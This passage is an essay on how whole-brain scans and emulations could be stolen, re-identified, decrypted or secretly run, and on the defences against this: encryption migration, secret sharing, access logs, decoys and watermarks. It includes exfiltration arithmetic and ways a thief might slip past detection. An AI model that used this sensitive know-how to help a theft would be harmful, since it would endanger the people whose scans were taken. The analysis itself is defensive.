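Raw images of a whole human brain would probably be too large for anyone to steal. The H01 scan takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes) for about one cubic millimetre of brain tissue. A human brain has a volume of around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of all of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 zettabytes (1.7 × 10^21 bytes).

A working model needs only the data that the tracing software and proofreaders extracted from the images. Suppose the brain has 10^14 connections. This agrees fairly well with H01, in which Shapson-Coe (2024) counts about 150 million synapses. Scaling that count up to the volume of the whole brain gives 1.8 × 10^14, which is probably too high because much of the brain is long-distance cabling with few synapses.

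The size of the file then depends on how many bytes each connection needs:

1. To say which neuron receives the signal, the file must pick out one of 86 billion. This takes 37 bits, since 2^37 is about 137 billion, and 37 bits fit into 5 bytes.
2. One more byte can record the strength of the connection on a scale of 256 steps.
3. If the file lists connections in order of the neuron that sends the signal, it doesn't have to repeat the sender's number each time.

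At 6 bytes per connection, the file is 6 × 10^14 bytes, or 600 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link, which is fast but ordinary for a research institution, carries 1.25 × 10^9 bytes a second. Dividing each size by that rate gives the transfer times below.

| Data | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| H01, raw images | 1.4 petabytes | 13 days |
| H01, list of connections | 0.9 gigabytes | 0.7 seconds |
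| Whole human brain, raw images | 1.7 zettabytes | 43,000 years |
| Whole human brain, list of connections | 600 terabytes | 5.6 days |

The list is nearly three million times smaller than the images. The images would fill about 56 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each, while the list would fill only 20, which one person could load into a car.

The finished model would also need settings for each cell and perhaps more detail about each synapse, but these wouldn't make it too large to steal. A kilobyte of settings for every neuron would add only 86 terabytes. If each connection needed 20 bytes instead of 6, the list of connections would grow to 2 petabytes and take about 19 days to transfer. The model would have to be thousands of times more detailed before its size became a serious obstacle.

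The estimate of 43,000 years is also based on today's network speeds, and a faster network would shorten it. A laboratory that imaged a whole brain in five years would have to move about 85 terabits of data a second, or 8,500 times what the 10-gigabit link can carry. An insider with access to that laboratory's network could in principle copy the images as fast as the microscopes produced them. But the thief would still need to store 1.7 zettabytes, and few people could hide that much storage.

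Raw brain images are fairly well protected by their size and the work needed to use them. A thief would have to copy an enormous number of images, then repeat years of work to trace the neurons. Once the custodian has done that tracing, a thief can ignore the images and steal the smaller, more portable result. The custodian may even delete the images to save money, keeping only the traced version.

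A custodian might notice a link running at full speed for five or six days, but a thief could copy the data more slowly. The attack on 23andMe lasted 144 days. Copying 600 terabytes over the same period would use about 390 megabits a second, or 4% of the link's capacity. Limits on outgoing data, which some AI companies use to protect their models, would slow such a theft further, but they wouldn't stop someone from taking the data away on 20 drives in a car.

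Scans of small brains can be copied too quickly for their size to protect them. *On human nanoscale synaptome* puts the images of one complete adult fruit fly brain at about 106 terabytes. Transferring them over the same link would take a day.

### Recognising the person

A thief could read whatever the custodian had stored with the scan without running an emulation. A DICOM file usually includes the patient's name, date of birth and record number, and often the reason for the examination. Custodians can remove these details before sharing an image, but sometimes the image alone can identify the patient.

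An MRI scan of the head captures the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the face from it. In a 2019 study, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic photographed 84 volunteers, reconstructed a face from each volunteer's MRI scan, and used commercial face-recognition software to match the reconstructions to the photographs. The software matched 70 of the 84 correctly (83%). In a 2021 study of 157 volunteers, the group matched 97% of the scans. After they used popular programs to remove or blur the faces, the software still matched between 28% and 38% of the scans.

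Many archives now require brain scans to be altered so that faces are harder to recognize. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) lists the Human Connectome Project and OpenNeuro, two large public collections of brain images, among them. One method removes everything except the brain, and another removes or masks only the face. Removing tissue can disrupt the programs that later measure the brain, so some researchers prefer to substitute an artificial face. *Fast refacing of MR images with a generative neural network* (2023) describes an AI method for generating one, which lowers the risk of recognition while keeping measurements of brain volume consistent.

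The danger in practice may be smaller than the 97% figure suggests. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), a set of expert recommendations, notes that large numbers of head scans have been public for years without any known successful attack through face recognition, and concludes that "the sky is not falling yet". Finding the right face among 157 is also much easier than finding it among everyone on the internet. If, for illustration, the software wrongly accepted one stranger in 10,000, a search through a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches. But a thief who had also stolen the clinic's patient list would have far fewer people to search, and the laboratory result would then be a better guide to the risk.

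The MRI scans that a clinic would probably take while the person was still alive could reveal their face. This is less of a concern for the scan from which someone might build an emulation, because technicians remove the brain from the skull before slicing it.

Recordings of brain activity can identify people too. Emily Finn and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 126 people on two days. They divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. The resulting table of numbers for each person is called a functional connectivity profile. They then matched each profile from one day to the most similar profile from the other. When people rested in the scanner on both days, the method picked the right person 93% to 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.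 When people did different things on the two days, accuracy fell to between 54% and 87%.

Later methods need much less data. In 2021 Gokce Sarar and colleagues trained small neural networks on such profiles and identified people with at least 99.5% accuracy from as little as 20 seconds of recording. To identify someone, the thief needs another sample labeled with that person's name, as with a fingerprint. Someone who volunteered for a brain study under their own name might have left one.

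A scan made after death contains no brain activity, so this method would apply only to activity recordings that the project had stored with the scan. But the MIDI report mentions forensic techniques that compare internal structures in three dimensions. A thief might use something similar to match the anatomy in an anonymous scan to an old hospital MRI, if preserving and slicing the brain had not distorted it too badly.

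### Reading memories from wiring

The thief might care more about what the person knew. No one has yet read a specific personal memory from a static map of a human brain, and no existing map is large enough to try. Neuroscientists are divided on whether it could ever work. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists, published in 2025 by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of its connections. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that someone could in principle extract a long-term memory from a static record of brain structure was about 40%.

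The 40% is an opinion about what is possible in principle. A thief with today's tools would first have to work out what the neurons respond to. The file might show that one neuron strongly excites another, but not that the first responds to the smell of bread and the second to a grandmother's kitchen. In a living animal, researchers find this out by presenting smells or pictures and recording what happens. With a static scan, the thief would have to infer it by following the wiring inwards from the eyes, ears and nose.

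Researchers can already do this to some extent in flies, with the brain model that Eon Systems used. But the circuits involved are much the same in every fly, so what researchers learn from one helps with the next. Personal memories are in the part of the wiring that differs between individuals. Studying other brains therefore wouldn't show a thief how a particular person's brain stores a bank password, and the thief might do better to run the scan as an emulation and ask it for the password.

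Signs of disease would be easier to extract. Pathologists already diagnose Alzheimer's disease by looking for clumps of protein in brain tissue, and a detailed scan would show these along with tumours and damage from old strokes. Since some brain diseases run in families, an insurer or a blackmailer might be interested in what the scan implied about the dead person's children.

A leaked brain scan could not be changed, and it could become more revealing as neuroscientists learned more. ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025) quotes a victim of the breach who told the UK regulator that leaked genetic information likewise "cannot be changed or reissued like a password or credit card number". The scan would also contain what the person remembered about other people. The relatives who appeared in 23andMe's stolen profiles had chosen to share their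 details with someone, but a friend who once told the dead person a secret would not have known that it might end up in a file.

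## How long could encryption keep a brain scan secret?

A thief who copied an encrypted scan would get what looks like random noise, and would need a key to recover the scan. Encryption is therefore the obvious protection against the kind of leak that has hit hospitals and DNA companies. But advances in mathematics and computing can break it, and a scan would have to stay secret for longer than almost any other data.

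### A secret with no expiry date

Nobody can cancel a leaked scan the way a bank cancels a card, and the scan might become more valuable over time. A thief who took it before human emulation was possible might learn little from it beyond signs of disease. Thirty years later, the same file might let the thief question the person or put copies to work.

How long a scan must stay secret depends on whom the secrecy protects. A woman who died at 75 might have remembered something private about her ten-year-old grandson, who could live for another 80 years. Her own interest in secrecy could last even longer, because if an emulation of her could suffer, running one without permission would be as wrong in 200 years as in 20. So 80 years is a low estimate, though it is already longer than the 72 years that the United States keeps individual census records closed.

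The US government adopted an encryption method called DES in 1977, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days. Today's keys are far longer, but no modern encryption method has been around for 80 years.

### How an archive would encrypt a scan

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt a file and to decrypt it. The usual method, AES, has keys of up to 256 bits, which allows 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. It is fast enough for very large files. But the sender and the recipient both need the key, so one has to get it to the other without anyone else seeing it.

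Public-key encryption removes that difficulty by giving the recipient two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key decrypts. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. A toy version with tiny primes works like this:

1. The archive picks the primes 2 and 11. It publishes their product, 22, and a second number, 3.
2. A laboratory wants to send the number 5. It raises 5 to the power of 3, which gives 125, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 15.
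3. The archive raises 15 to the power of its private number, 7, and divides by 22. The remainder is 5, the original message.

The archive used the primes 2 and 11 to find its private number, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. An eavesdropper who could factor 22 into 2 and 11 could find it the same way. Factoring 22 is easy, but a typical real key is 2,048 bits (617 digits) long, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that kind and size.

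Elliptic-curve cryptography does a similar job with shorter keys and relies on a different mathematical problem. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a powerful enough one could break both methods. The NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified networks, has warned of this for years (NSA 2022).

Public-key encryption is too slow for a file of hundreds of terabytes, so an archive would normally combine it with symmetric encryption such as AES. It would encrypt the scan with a random AES key, encrypt that key with the archive's public key, and store the encrypted key next to the encrypted scan. Computers connecting over the internet similarly use public-key methods to agree on a temporary symmetric key. In both cases, an attacker who broke the public-key step would obtain the symmetric key and could read the scan without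 finding any flaw in AES.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A thief who can't read an encrypted file can keep it until someone learns how to decrypt it. Security engineers call this harvest now, decrypt later, and *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a joint warning from the NSA and two other US agencies, described it as a future danger. In December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information. It gave no examples, but the claim is plausible because storing the data is cheap. The wiring of a whole human brain might fit on 20 hard drives, and a thief could copy it to new ones every few years.

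A thief who wanted to run the scan would also have to wait for emulation to work, and the two waits would overlap. If the encryption took 20 years to break and emulation took 30 years to develop, the thief would wait 30 years with or without the encryption.

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the custodian needs to move to stronger encryption, and *z* the number of years until attackers can break the current kind. The custodian has a problem if

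*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last file that the custodian encrypts in the old way, *y* years from now, must stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now. If attackers can break the encryption before then, anyone who has copied the file can read it while it still needs to be secret.

For a scan, *x* is 80 years. *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, cites experts who thought a code-breaking quantum computer might arrive in 10 to 20 years, or 8 to 18 years from the end of 2026. For *y*, Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that a presidential order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to new encryption, with a 2030 deadline for the key exchange on their most valuable systems. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027. The table shows how long a thief could read the last scan encrypted in the old way while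 it was still sensitive. The 40-year column is a more optimistic guess.

| Time needed to migrate | Encryption breaks in 8 years | In 18 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72.5 years | 62.5 years | 40.5 years |
| 4 years | 76 years | 66 years | 44 years |
| 9 years | 80 years (the maximum) | 71 years | 49 years |

Every combination fails the test, and even an instant migration would, because 80 is more than 40. Migrating quickly does little to protect a scan that a thief has already harvested. It mainly reduces the number of scans that a custodian encrypts the old way.

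No human scan exists, and by the time one does, custodians will presumably have stopped using RSA. The people at risk now are those whose brain images and activity recordings are already in archives, and those records reveal much less than a scan would. But Mosca's inequality will still apply to a future scan. Once the custodian has migrated, *y* is zero and *z* becomes the life of the new algorithm, which would have to be at least 80 years. Nobody can estimate with any confidence how long the algorithm will last, and the events of late 2026 have made it harder.

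### The findings of 2026

In September 2026, two people working with AI agents broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with its AI model Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

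Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The usual formula for the best factoring method on ordinary computers supports this, since it implies that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. The records are therefore a concern for old systems with short RSA keys, but they don't threaten the usual 2,048-bit keys unless someone finds a better method.

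On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to change algorithms quickly.

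Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a second statement, made with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but neither company has named an algorithm. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

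Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects outsiders' guesses about the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. However, Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap in its guidance, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought anyone could soon break keys of that size.

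On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate set of papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the work only slightly weakens the basis of two encryption standards. An attacker would still need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

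| Finding | Encryption affected | Does the attack need a quantum computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring records, September | RSA with keys of up to 896 bits, and probably 1,024 bits for well-equipped attackers | No |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, 30 November | Two lattice-based standards, including one called ML-KEM, slightly and in theory | Yes |
| Undisclosed discoveries, 2 December | Some cryptography in use, not named, but not the US post-quantum standards | Not disclosed |

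Nobody has announced a weakness in AES. The undisclosed discoveries probably affect only public-key systems, because the official remedy is to replace public-key algorithms, which would not fix a flaw in AES.

The undisclosed discoveries also change how a custodian should think about *z*. People might notice someone building a code-breaking quantum computer, but a mathematical shortcut needs no special machine, and whoever finds one can keep it secret. The two companies point out that these weaknesses have always existed and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A custodian might still believe a scan was safe years after someone had learned to read it.

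Official timetables have also become outdated quickly. In October the US standards agency NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. The plan discourages using RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Soghoian reports that NIST promised a faster timetable about six weeks later.

### Better algorithms and re-encryption

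Post-quantum algorithms base the public-key step on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving a large set of equations with small random errors added. The method taught in school would solve the equations without the errors, but each step of that method adds the errors together until they hide the answer. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's lattice results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

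A custodian who shared only some of that confidence could use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm has a 1% chance of being broken each year. Its chance of lasting 80 years is 0.99^80, or about 45%. A hybrid of two such algorithms has about a 69% chance if they fail independently. They might not, since an AI model that is good at finding one kind of weakness may be good at finding others.

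A brain archive could also do without public-key encryption. A website needs it to exchange keys with strangers, but an archive deals with few people and could hand each one an AES key in person. Quantum computers pose much less danger to AES. The best known quantum search method would reduce the work of trying all 2^256 keys to about 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion steps a second. Someone might still find a faster attack, but for a secret that has to last 80 years, AES with a hand-delivered key looks much safer than anything that depends on RSA or elliptic curves.

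If an algorithm started to look weak, the custodian could re-encrypt the scan with another. The NSA recommends that organisations list where they use each algorithm and make sure they can replace it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to replace algorithms as more important than confidence in any one of them.

The quick way to re-encrypt a scan is to decrypt the small AES key and encrypt it again with a stronger public-key algorithm, leaving the huge file unchanged. But a thief might have copied the old encrypted key years before. If that thief later broke the old algorithm and then stole the file, the recovered AES key would still open it. The more thorough method is to encrypt the whole file again with a new AES key, which for 600 terabytes would take days rather than seconds, and to do the same for every backup.

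Either way, re-encryption protects a scan only from future thefts, because the custodian can't re-encrypt a copy that a thief already has.

### Keeping the encrypted file out of reach

A custodian can prevent remote harvesting by storing the file offline, for instance on 20 drives in a vault. A thief would then have to enter the building or bribe someone who worked there. But few drives would last 80 years, so staff would have to copy the scan onto new ones many times. Each time, a dishonest technician could make an extra copy, or a careless one could damage the only good copy. Offline storage also suits a finished scan much better than one that software and proofreaders are still working on.

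Another option is to divide the secret among several custodians so that no single one can reveal it. Adi Shamir described a way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random line that passes through 7 when *x* is 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the custodians its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the 7. A single point doesn't, because lines through it can have any height at *x* = 0. To require all three custodians, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite set of numbers, so that one share alone gives no clue to the key.

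Splitting the key would protect against a dishonest custodian, but not against harvesting. A thief with the encrypted file could ignore the shares and wait for the encryption to break. Splitting the file itself would prevent this, because a thief with too few shares could learn nothing about the scan, however good their computers or mathematics became. It would take more storage, since each share is as large as the original. Five shares of a 600-terabyte scan would take up 3 petabytes, or about 100 drives, which a well-funded archive could afford.

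The custodians could also refresh their shares. In the example, they might add the heights of another random line that starts at 0, such as *y* = 2*x*. Their shares become 12, 17 and 22, which still give the key, 7. But a thief who stole the first custodian's old share, 10, and later the second's new share, 17, would calculate the wrong key, 3. If the custodians refreshed the shares every year and destroyed the old ones, the thief would have to steal enough shares within the same year.

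Secret sharing seems the strongest of the remedies against a patient thief, but if the owner sent the shares over the internet under ordinary encryption, someone could record them all and decrypt them later. Couriers would have to carry them instead. Anyone who wanted to use the scan would also have to bring enough shares together on one computer, which an attacker might already have compromised.

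### Losing the key

Strong encryption can also lock out the people it is meant to serve. If a custodian loses the only key to a scan, the scan becomes unusable, and there is no brain left to rescan. People often lose valuable keys. *Lost Passwords Lock Millionaires Out of Their Bitcoin Fortunes* (Nathaniel Popper, 2021) reported an estimate that about 20% of existing bitcoin was in lost or otherwise stranded wallets. Custodians may also not last long enough to keep a secret for 80 years. 23andMe went bankrupt 19 years after its founding.

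Extra copies of the key, like extra copies of an emulation, make loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose that over 80 years each custodian has a 20% chance of losing whatever it holds and a 20% chance of letting a thief copy it. Assume also that these events are independent and that nobody refreshes or replaces the shares.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief gets the key |
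|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the key | 20% | 20% |
| Five custodians each hold the whole key | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five hold shares, and any two are enough | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five hold shares, and any three are enough | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Five hold shares, and all five are needed | 67% | 0.03% |

Requiring three shares out of five is better in both respects than relying on one custodian. Custodians who checked on one another and replaced lost shares could do better still. As with emulation hosts, the percentages would be worse if the custodians shared weaknesses, so it would help to choose different kinds of institution in different countries.

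The best number of shares to require also depends on which outcome the person fears more. Someone who sees emulation as their only chance of survival might let any two of the five custodians open the scan, while a person who dreads waking up as a captive might require all five and accept that the scan would probably never run.

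## What would it take to run a stolen scan, and would anyone know?

To run a decrypted scan as an emulation, a thief would also need software that reproduces how neurons behave, a very large computer, a simulated body and surroundings, and enough skill to produce a coherent mind. Nobody has that software for a human brain yet, but once a legitimate project has emulated someone, a thief could buy or copy much of what it built.

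### Software and skill

A scan shows how a brain was wired, but it doesn't contain the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, treats finding these rules as a separate problem from scanning. Biologists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds or seconds, but they know far less about how connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and weeks. The microscopes that can see single synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse again the next day.

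An emulation whose connections never changed might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. If its connections changed by slightly wrong rules, it might drift away from the original person, as someone might on long-term medication, or turn out "effectively drunk or insane", in the post's words. A thief who wanted a password might need only a few lucid minutes, but one who wanted a skilled worker would need the emulation to stay sane for months. A thief could also restart a failed emulation with different settings as often as necessary, without seeking ethical approval.

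The post estimates that the laboratory measurements behind these rules could cost between $100 million and $10 billion. Few criminals could pay that, but they might be able to use software that a laboratory had already developed. Most differences between people are probably in their wiring, so software developed for one brain should work on others with modest adjustments. Once one laboratory published such software, or lost it in a break-in, thieves could run many of the scans they had already stockpiled.

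Some stolen scans might never run properly, because nobody knows yet which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human connectome would take up between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. They expect early projects to keep enough of the raw images to show structures inside cells. A thief who had taken only a 600-terabyte list of connections might learn years later that the emulation needed details visible only in the images.

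### A body and somewhere to be

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulated bodies and surroundings that are adequate for an emulation to function from ones that are convincing, meaning hard to tell from the real thing. They thought that the game engines of 2008 were probably adequate for testing, but suggested that a convincing world might be necessary for an emulation's long-term mental health. A captor who wanted years of work would therefore have more reason to provide a convincing world than an interrogator would.

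Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computing power needed to run a stolen scan. Simulating all the body's muscles would take an estimated 100 trillion operations a second, and a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion. About 15 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies use, could do both, while the brain itself would need thousands.

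### Computing power

The requirements rise steeply with the level of biological detail. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running at normal speed. The last column shows when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The first date is for prices following the fast trend in supercomputers, and the second is for prices following the slower trend in ordinary computers.

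| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year when $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Every neuron and connection, in simplified form | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each small part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| The same parts, with about 100 chemicals in each | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
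| The same parts, with about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 to 2093 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

China's LineShine supercomputer has 22,680 nodes, with a total of about 13,000 terabytes of memory, and can perform at most 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second. In theory, that is enough to run the simplified model in the second row. The machine also has enough memory for the electrical model in the third row, but it would run that model about 3,700 times slower than real time, so an hour of the emulation's experience would take five months.

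In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used most of LineShine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has. The program sustained about 1% of the theoretical peak speed of the nodes it used. Brain simulations send huge numbers of tiny messages between processors and fetch data scattered across memory, so processors spend much of their time waiting. Peak speed therefore overstates how close the hardware is to being able to run a brain emulation.

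CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that a thief couldn't. Its wiring never changes and is random within limits set by MRI data, so it doesn't simulate a particular person. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a formula instead of looking them up. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. A particular person's connections reflect a lifetime of experience, and no short formula can regenerate them, so a thief would have to keep all of them in memory.

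*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a more recent estimate for a particular person's brain. It starts with a model that divides each neuron into five parts, while Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical model uses about 10,000 parts per neuron. The simpler model would need 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second if the program updated every synapse 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so the program could avoid most of that work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. Memory then becomes the main obstacle, because the program must keep the state of every synapse available even when the synapse is inactive.

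The post estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with a central figure of 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip. That central figure looks too low, because the post also estimates that the emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, and 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold only 1.6 petabytes. Even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips, so the top of the range, 40,000 chips at $80,000 an hour, seems a better guide unless someone finds a reliable way to compress the synapses. The post's author, who used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations, also treats such compression as uncertain.

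### How a useless file becomes usable

At $80,000 an hour, running one emulation for a year would cost $700 million. A government could afford that, but a criminal gang would probably have to wait for prices to fall. If the cost falls tenfold every *D* years, a thief who can pay *B* an hour for something that now costs *C* must wait

*D* × log₁₀(*C* / *B*) years.

Suppose a gang steals a scan when emulation costs $80,000 an hour, but can afford only $80 an hour. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000, or tenfold three times, before the gang can run the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the price of processing power in ordinary computers was falling tenfold every 6.4 years. At that rate, the gang would wait about 19 years.

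| What the thief can pay per hour | Tenfold fall every 4.8 years | Every 6.4 years | Every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 5 years | 6 years | 15 years |
| $800 | 10 years | 13 years | 30 years |
| $80 | 14 years | 19 years | 45 years |
| $8 | 19 years | 26 years | 60 years |

The first column uses the rate that Sandberg and Bostrom found for memory, and the last allows for a slowdown. Their fast forecast for processing power has already failed. It implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations a second by 2019, but at roughly $30,000 per H100, the same money buys about 2 × 10^15. Their slower forecast, which gave 2042, still looks reasonable. Memory prices have fallen more slowly since 2008 than before, so the last column may be closest for an emulation that needs mostly memory. In the bottom row, a copy would cost about as much per hour to run as a poorly paid worker in a rich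 country. Even in the last column, reaching that cost takes 60 years, less than the 80 years a scan should stay secret.

Better software could shorten the wait. Someone might train a smaller AI model to imitate an emulation, but they would first have to run the full emulation to produce examples, and the imitation might not stay faithful for long. A thief could also accept a slower emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation in which 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second of a brain-sized network. At that speed, a one-minute answer would take more than eight years.

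### Old memories and current ones

An emulation started from a stolen scan would remember nothing after the brain's death. If the person had agreed to be scanned, it might guess what had happened, but it wouldn't know the year, and many of the passwords it remembered would have expired. A copy started from a stolen snapshot of a running emulation would remember everything up to the backup, and might carry on mid-sentence, unaware that it was now a prisoner. A captor could use either for labour, interrogation or torture, but only the copy from the snapshot would know about recent events.

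In qntm's 2021 short story "Lena", written as an encyclopedia article, people around the world copy a brain scan made in 2031 and run it for decades. Its users find that it works most willingly when told that the year is 2033, because it then believes that emulation is still new and exciting. The story shows how a captor could exploit a scan's outdated memories, though a recent scan would be harder to fool about the date.

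### Would the original find out?

A copy and its original share no experiences after the copying, so the original wouldn't feel the copy's pain or remember its work. The copy could call for help only through a computer that the thief controlled. If the thief had taken a scan, the original would probably be dead, leaving only the custodian or the family to notice.

Colleagues might not find an extra copy of an emulation suspicious. Hanson expects useful emulations to copy themselves routinely, often for tasks that last less than a day. If an emulation had a thousand lawful copies, a colleague who met one more would have no reason to report it.

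The custodian could look for signs of a theft in its access logs, which record who opened which file and when. Keeping a copy of the logs on a separate machine would make them harder for an intruder to erase. The logs wouldn't record the theft of a backup drive, and they wouldn't help much against an administrator who copies scans as part of the job, since the illicit copy would look like all the others. Someone also has to act on the warning signs, which 23andMe was slow to do. Even a perfect log would show only that someone had read the file, not whether anyone had run it.

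A custodian could also store decoy scans that nobody has reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if someone tries to read one. Randomly generated wiring like CerebroSim's might make a good decoy, because it would look like a brain without being a copy of anyone's. Decoys would catch an intruder who was browsing, but not an insider who knew which files were real or a thief who copied a whole disk and examined it offline.

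The custodian could also mark the real scans by very slightly changing a few connection strengths in each copy it shared, using a different pattern for each recipient. If a stolen copy turned up for sale and the custodian could get hold of it, the pattern would identify the recipient who had leaked it. But two dishonest recipients could find the marks by comparing their copies, and learning would gradually overwrite the marks once the emulation was running. The remote location-finder that IEET's essay calls for has a similar limit, since it could report only from a machine with an internet connection.

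In the early years, the best sign that someone was running a stolen scan would be unusual computer use. Few customers rent 40,000 chips at once, and emulation has a distinctive pattern. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation running at normal speed would need all its chips to synchronise every tenth of a millisecond, and it couldn't use the special circuits that make such chips fast at AI. A cloud company could look for that pattern without reading anyone's data. But it couldn't tell a stolen emulation from a lawful one, and it wouldn't see emulations running on a government's own machines or on stolen computing time. The sign would also become less useful as costs fell, because by the time a gang could afford to run an emulation, the necessary hardware might no longer attract attention.

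A leaked secret is the only one of these signs that the original might notice personally. A lawyer might realise that an opponent knew something she had never told anyone. But she would probably suspect a hacked account or an indiscreet friend first, and she would notice nothing if the thief only wanted the copy for its labour. She could set a trap by memorising the password to a fake bank account and waiting for someone to use it. But the copy would remember setting the trap and might reveal it under pressure. The trap would work better if her bank created the account and let her believe it was real, but few people would want their bank to deceive them.

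No one has tested these methods against a real emulation thief. Together they would probably catch many careless thieves, especially while running an emulation still required a data centre. But an insider who copied a scan during routine work and ran it decades later on private hardware might evade them all.

### Proving which copy is which

Banks usually check identity by asking for something the customer knows, such as a password, or by measuring something about the customer, such as a voice. Both methods rely on no one else having the customer's mind. A fresh copy knows the same passwords and the name of the same childhood pet, and it speaks with the same rhythm. It may also believe that it is the original, so a lie detector wouldn't help.

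The exception is anything the original has learned since the copy was made. A friend could ask about yesterday's conversation, which a copy from last week's backup wouldn't know about. This works only between people who talk often, and only until the thief steals a newer snapshot.

A more dependable check would use something outside the mind, such as a private key locked inside a separate chip. The bank sends a new random number each time, the chip signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the number changes, a thief can't reuse an old signature. The chip must never reveal the key to the emulation or include it in a snapshot, or a thief who copied the mind would get the key too. The signature method must also be secure, and the discoveries of 2026 cast some doubt on the older methods.

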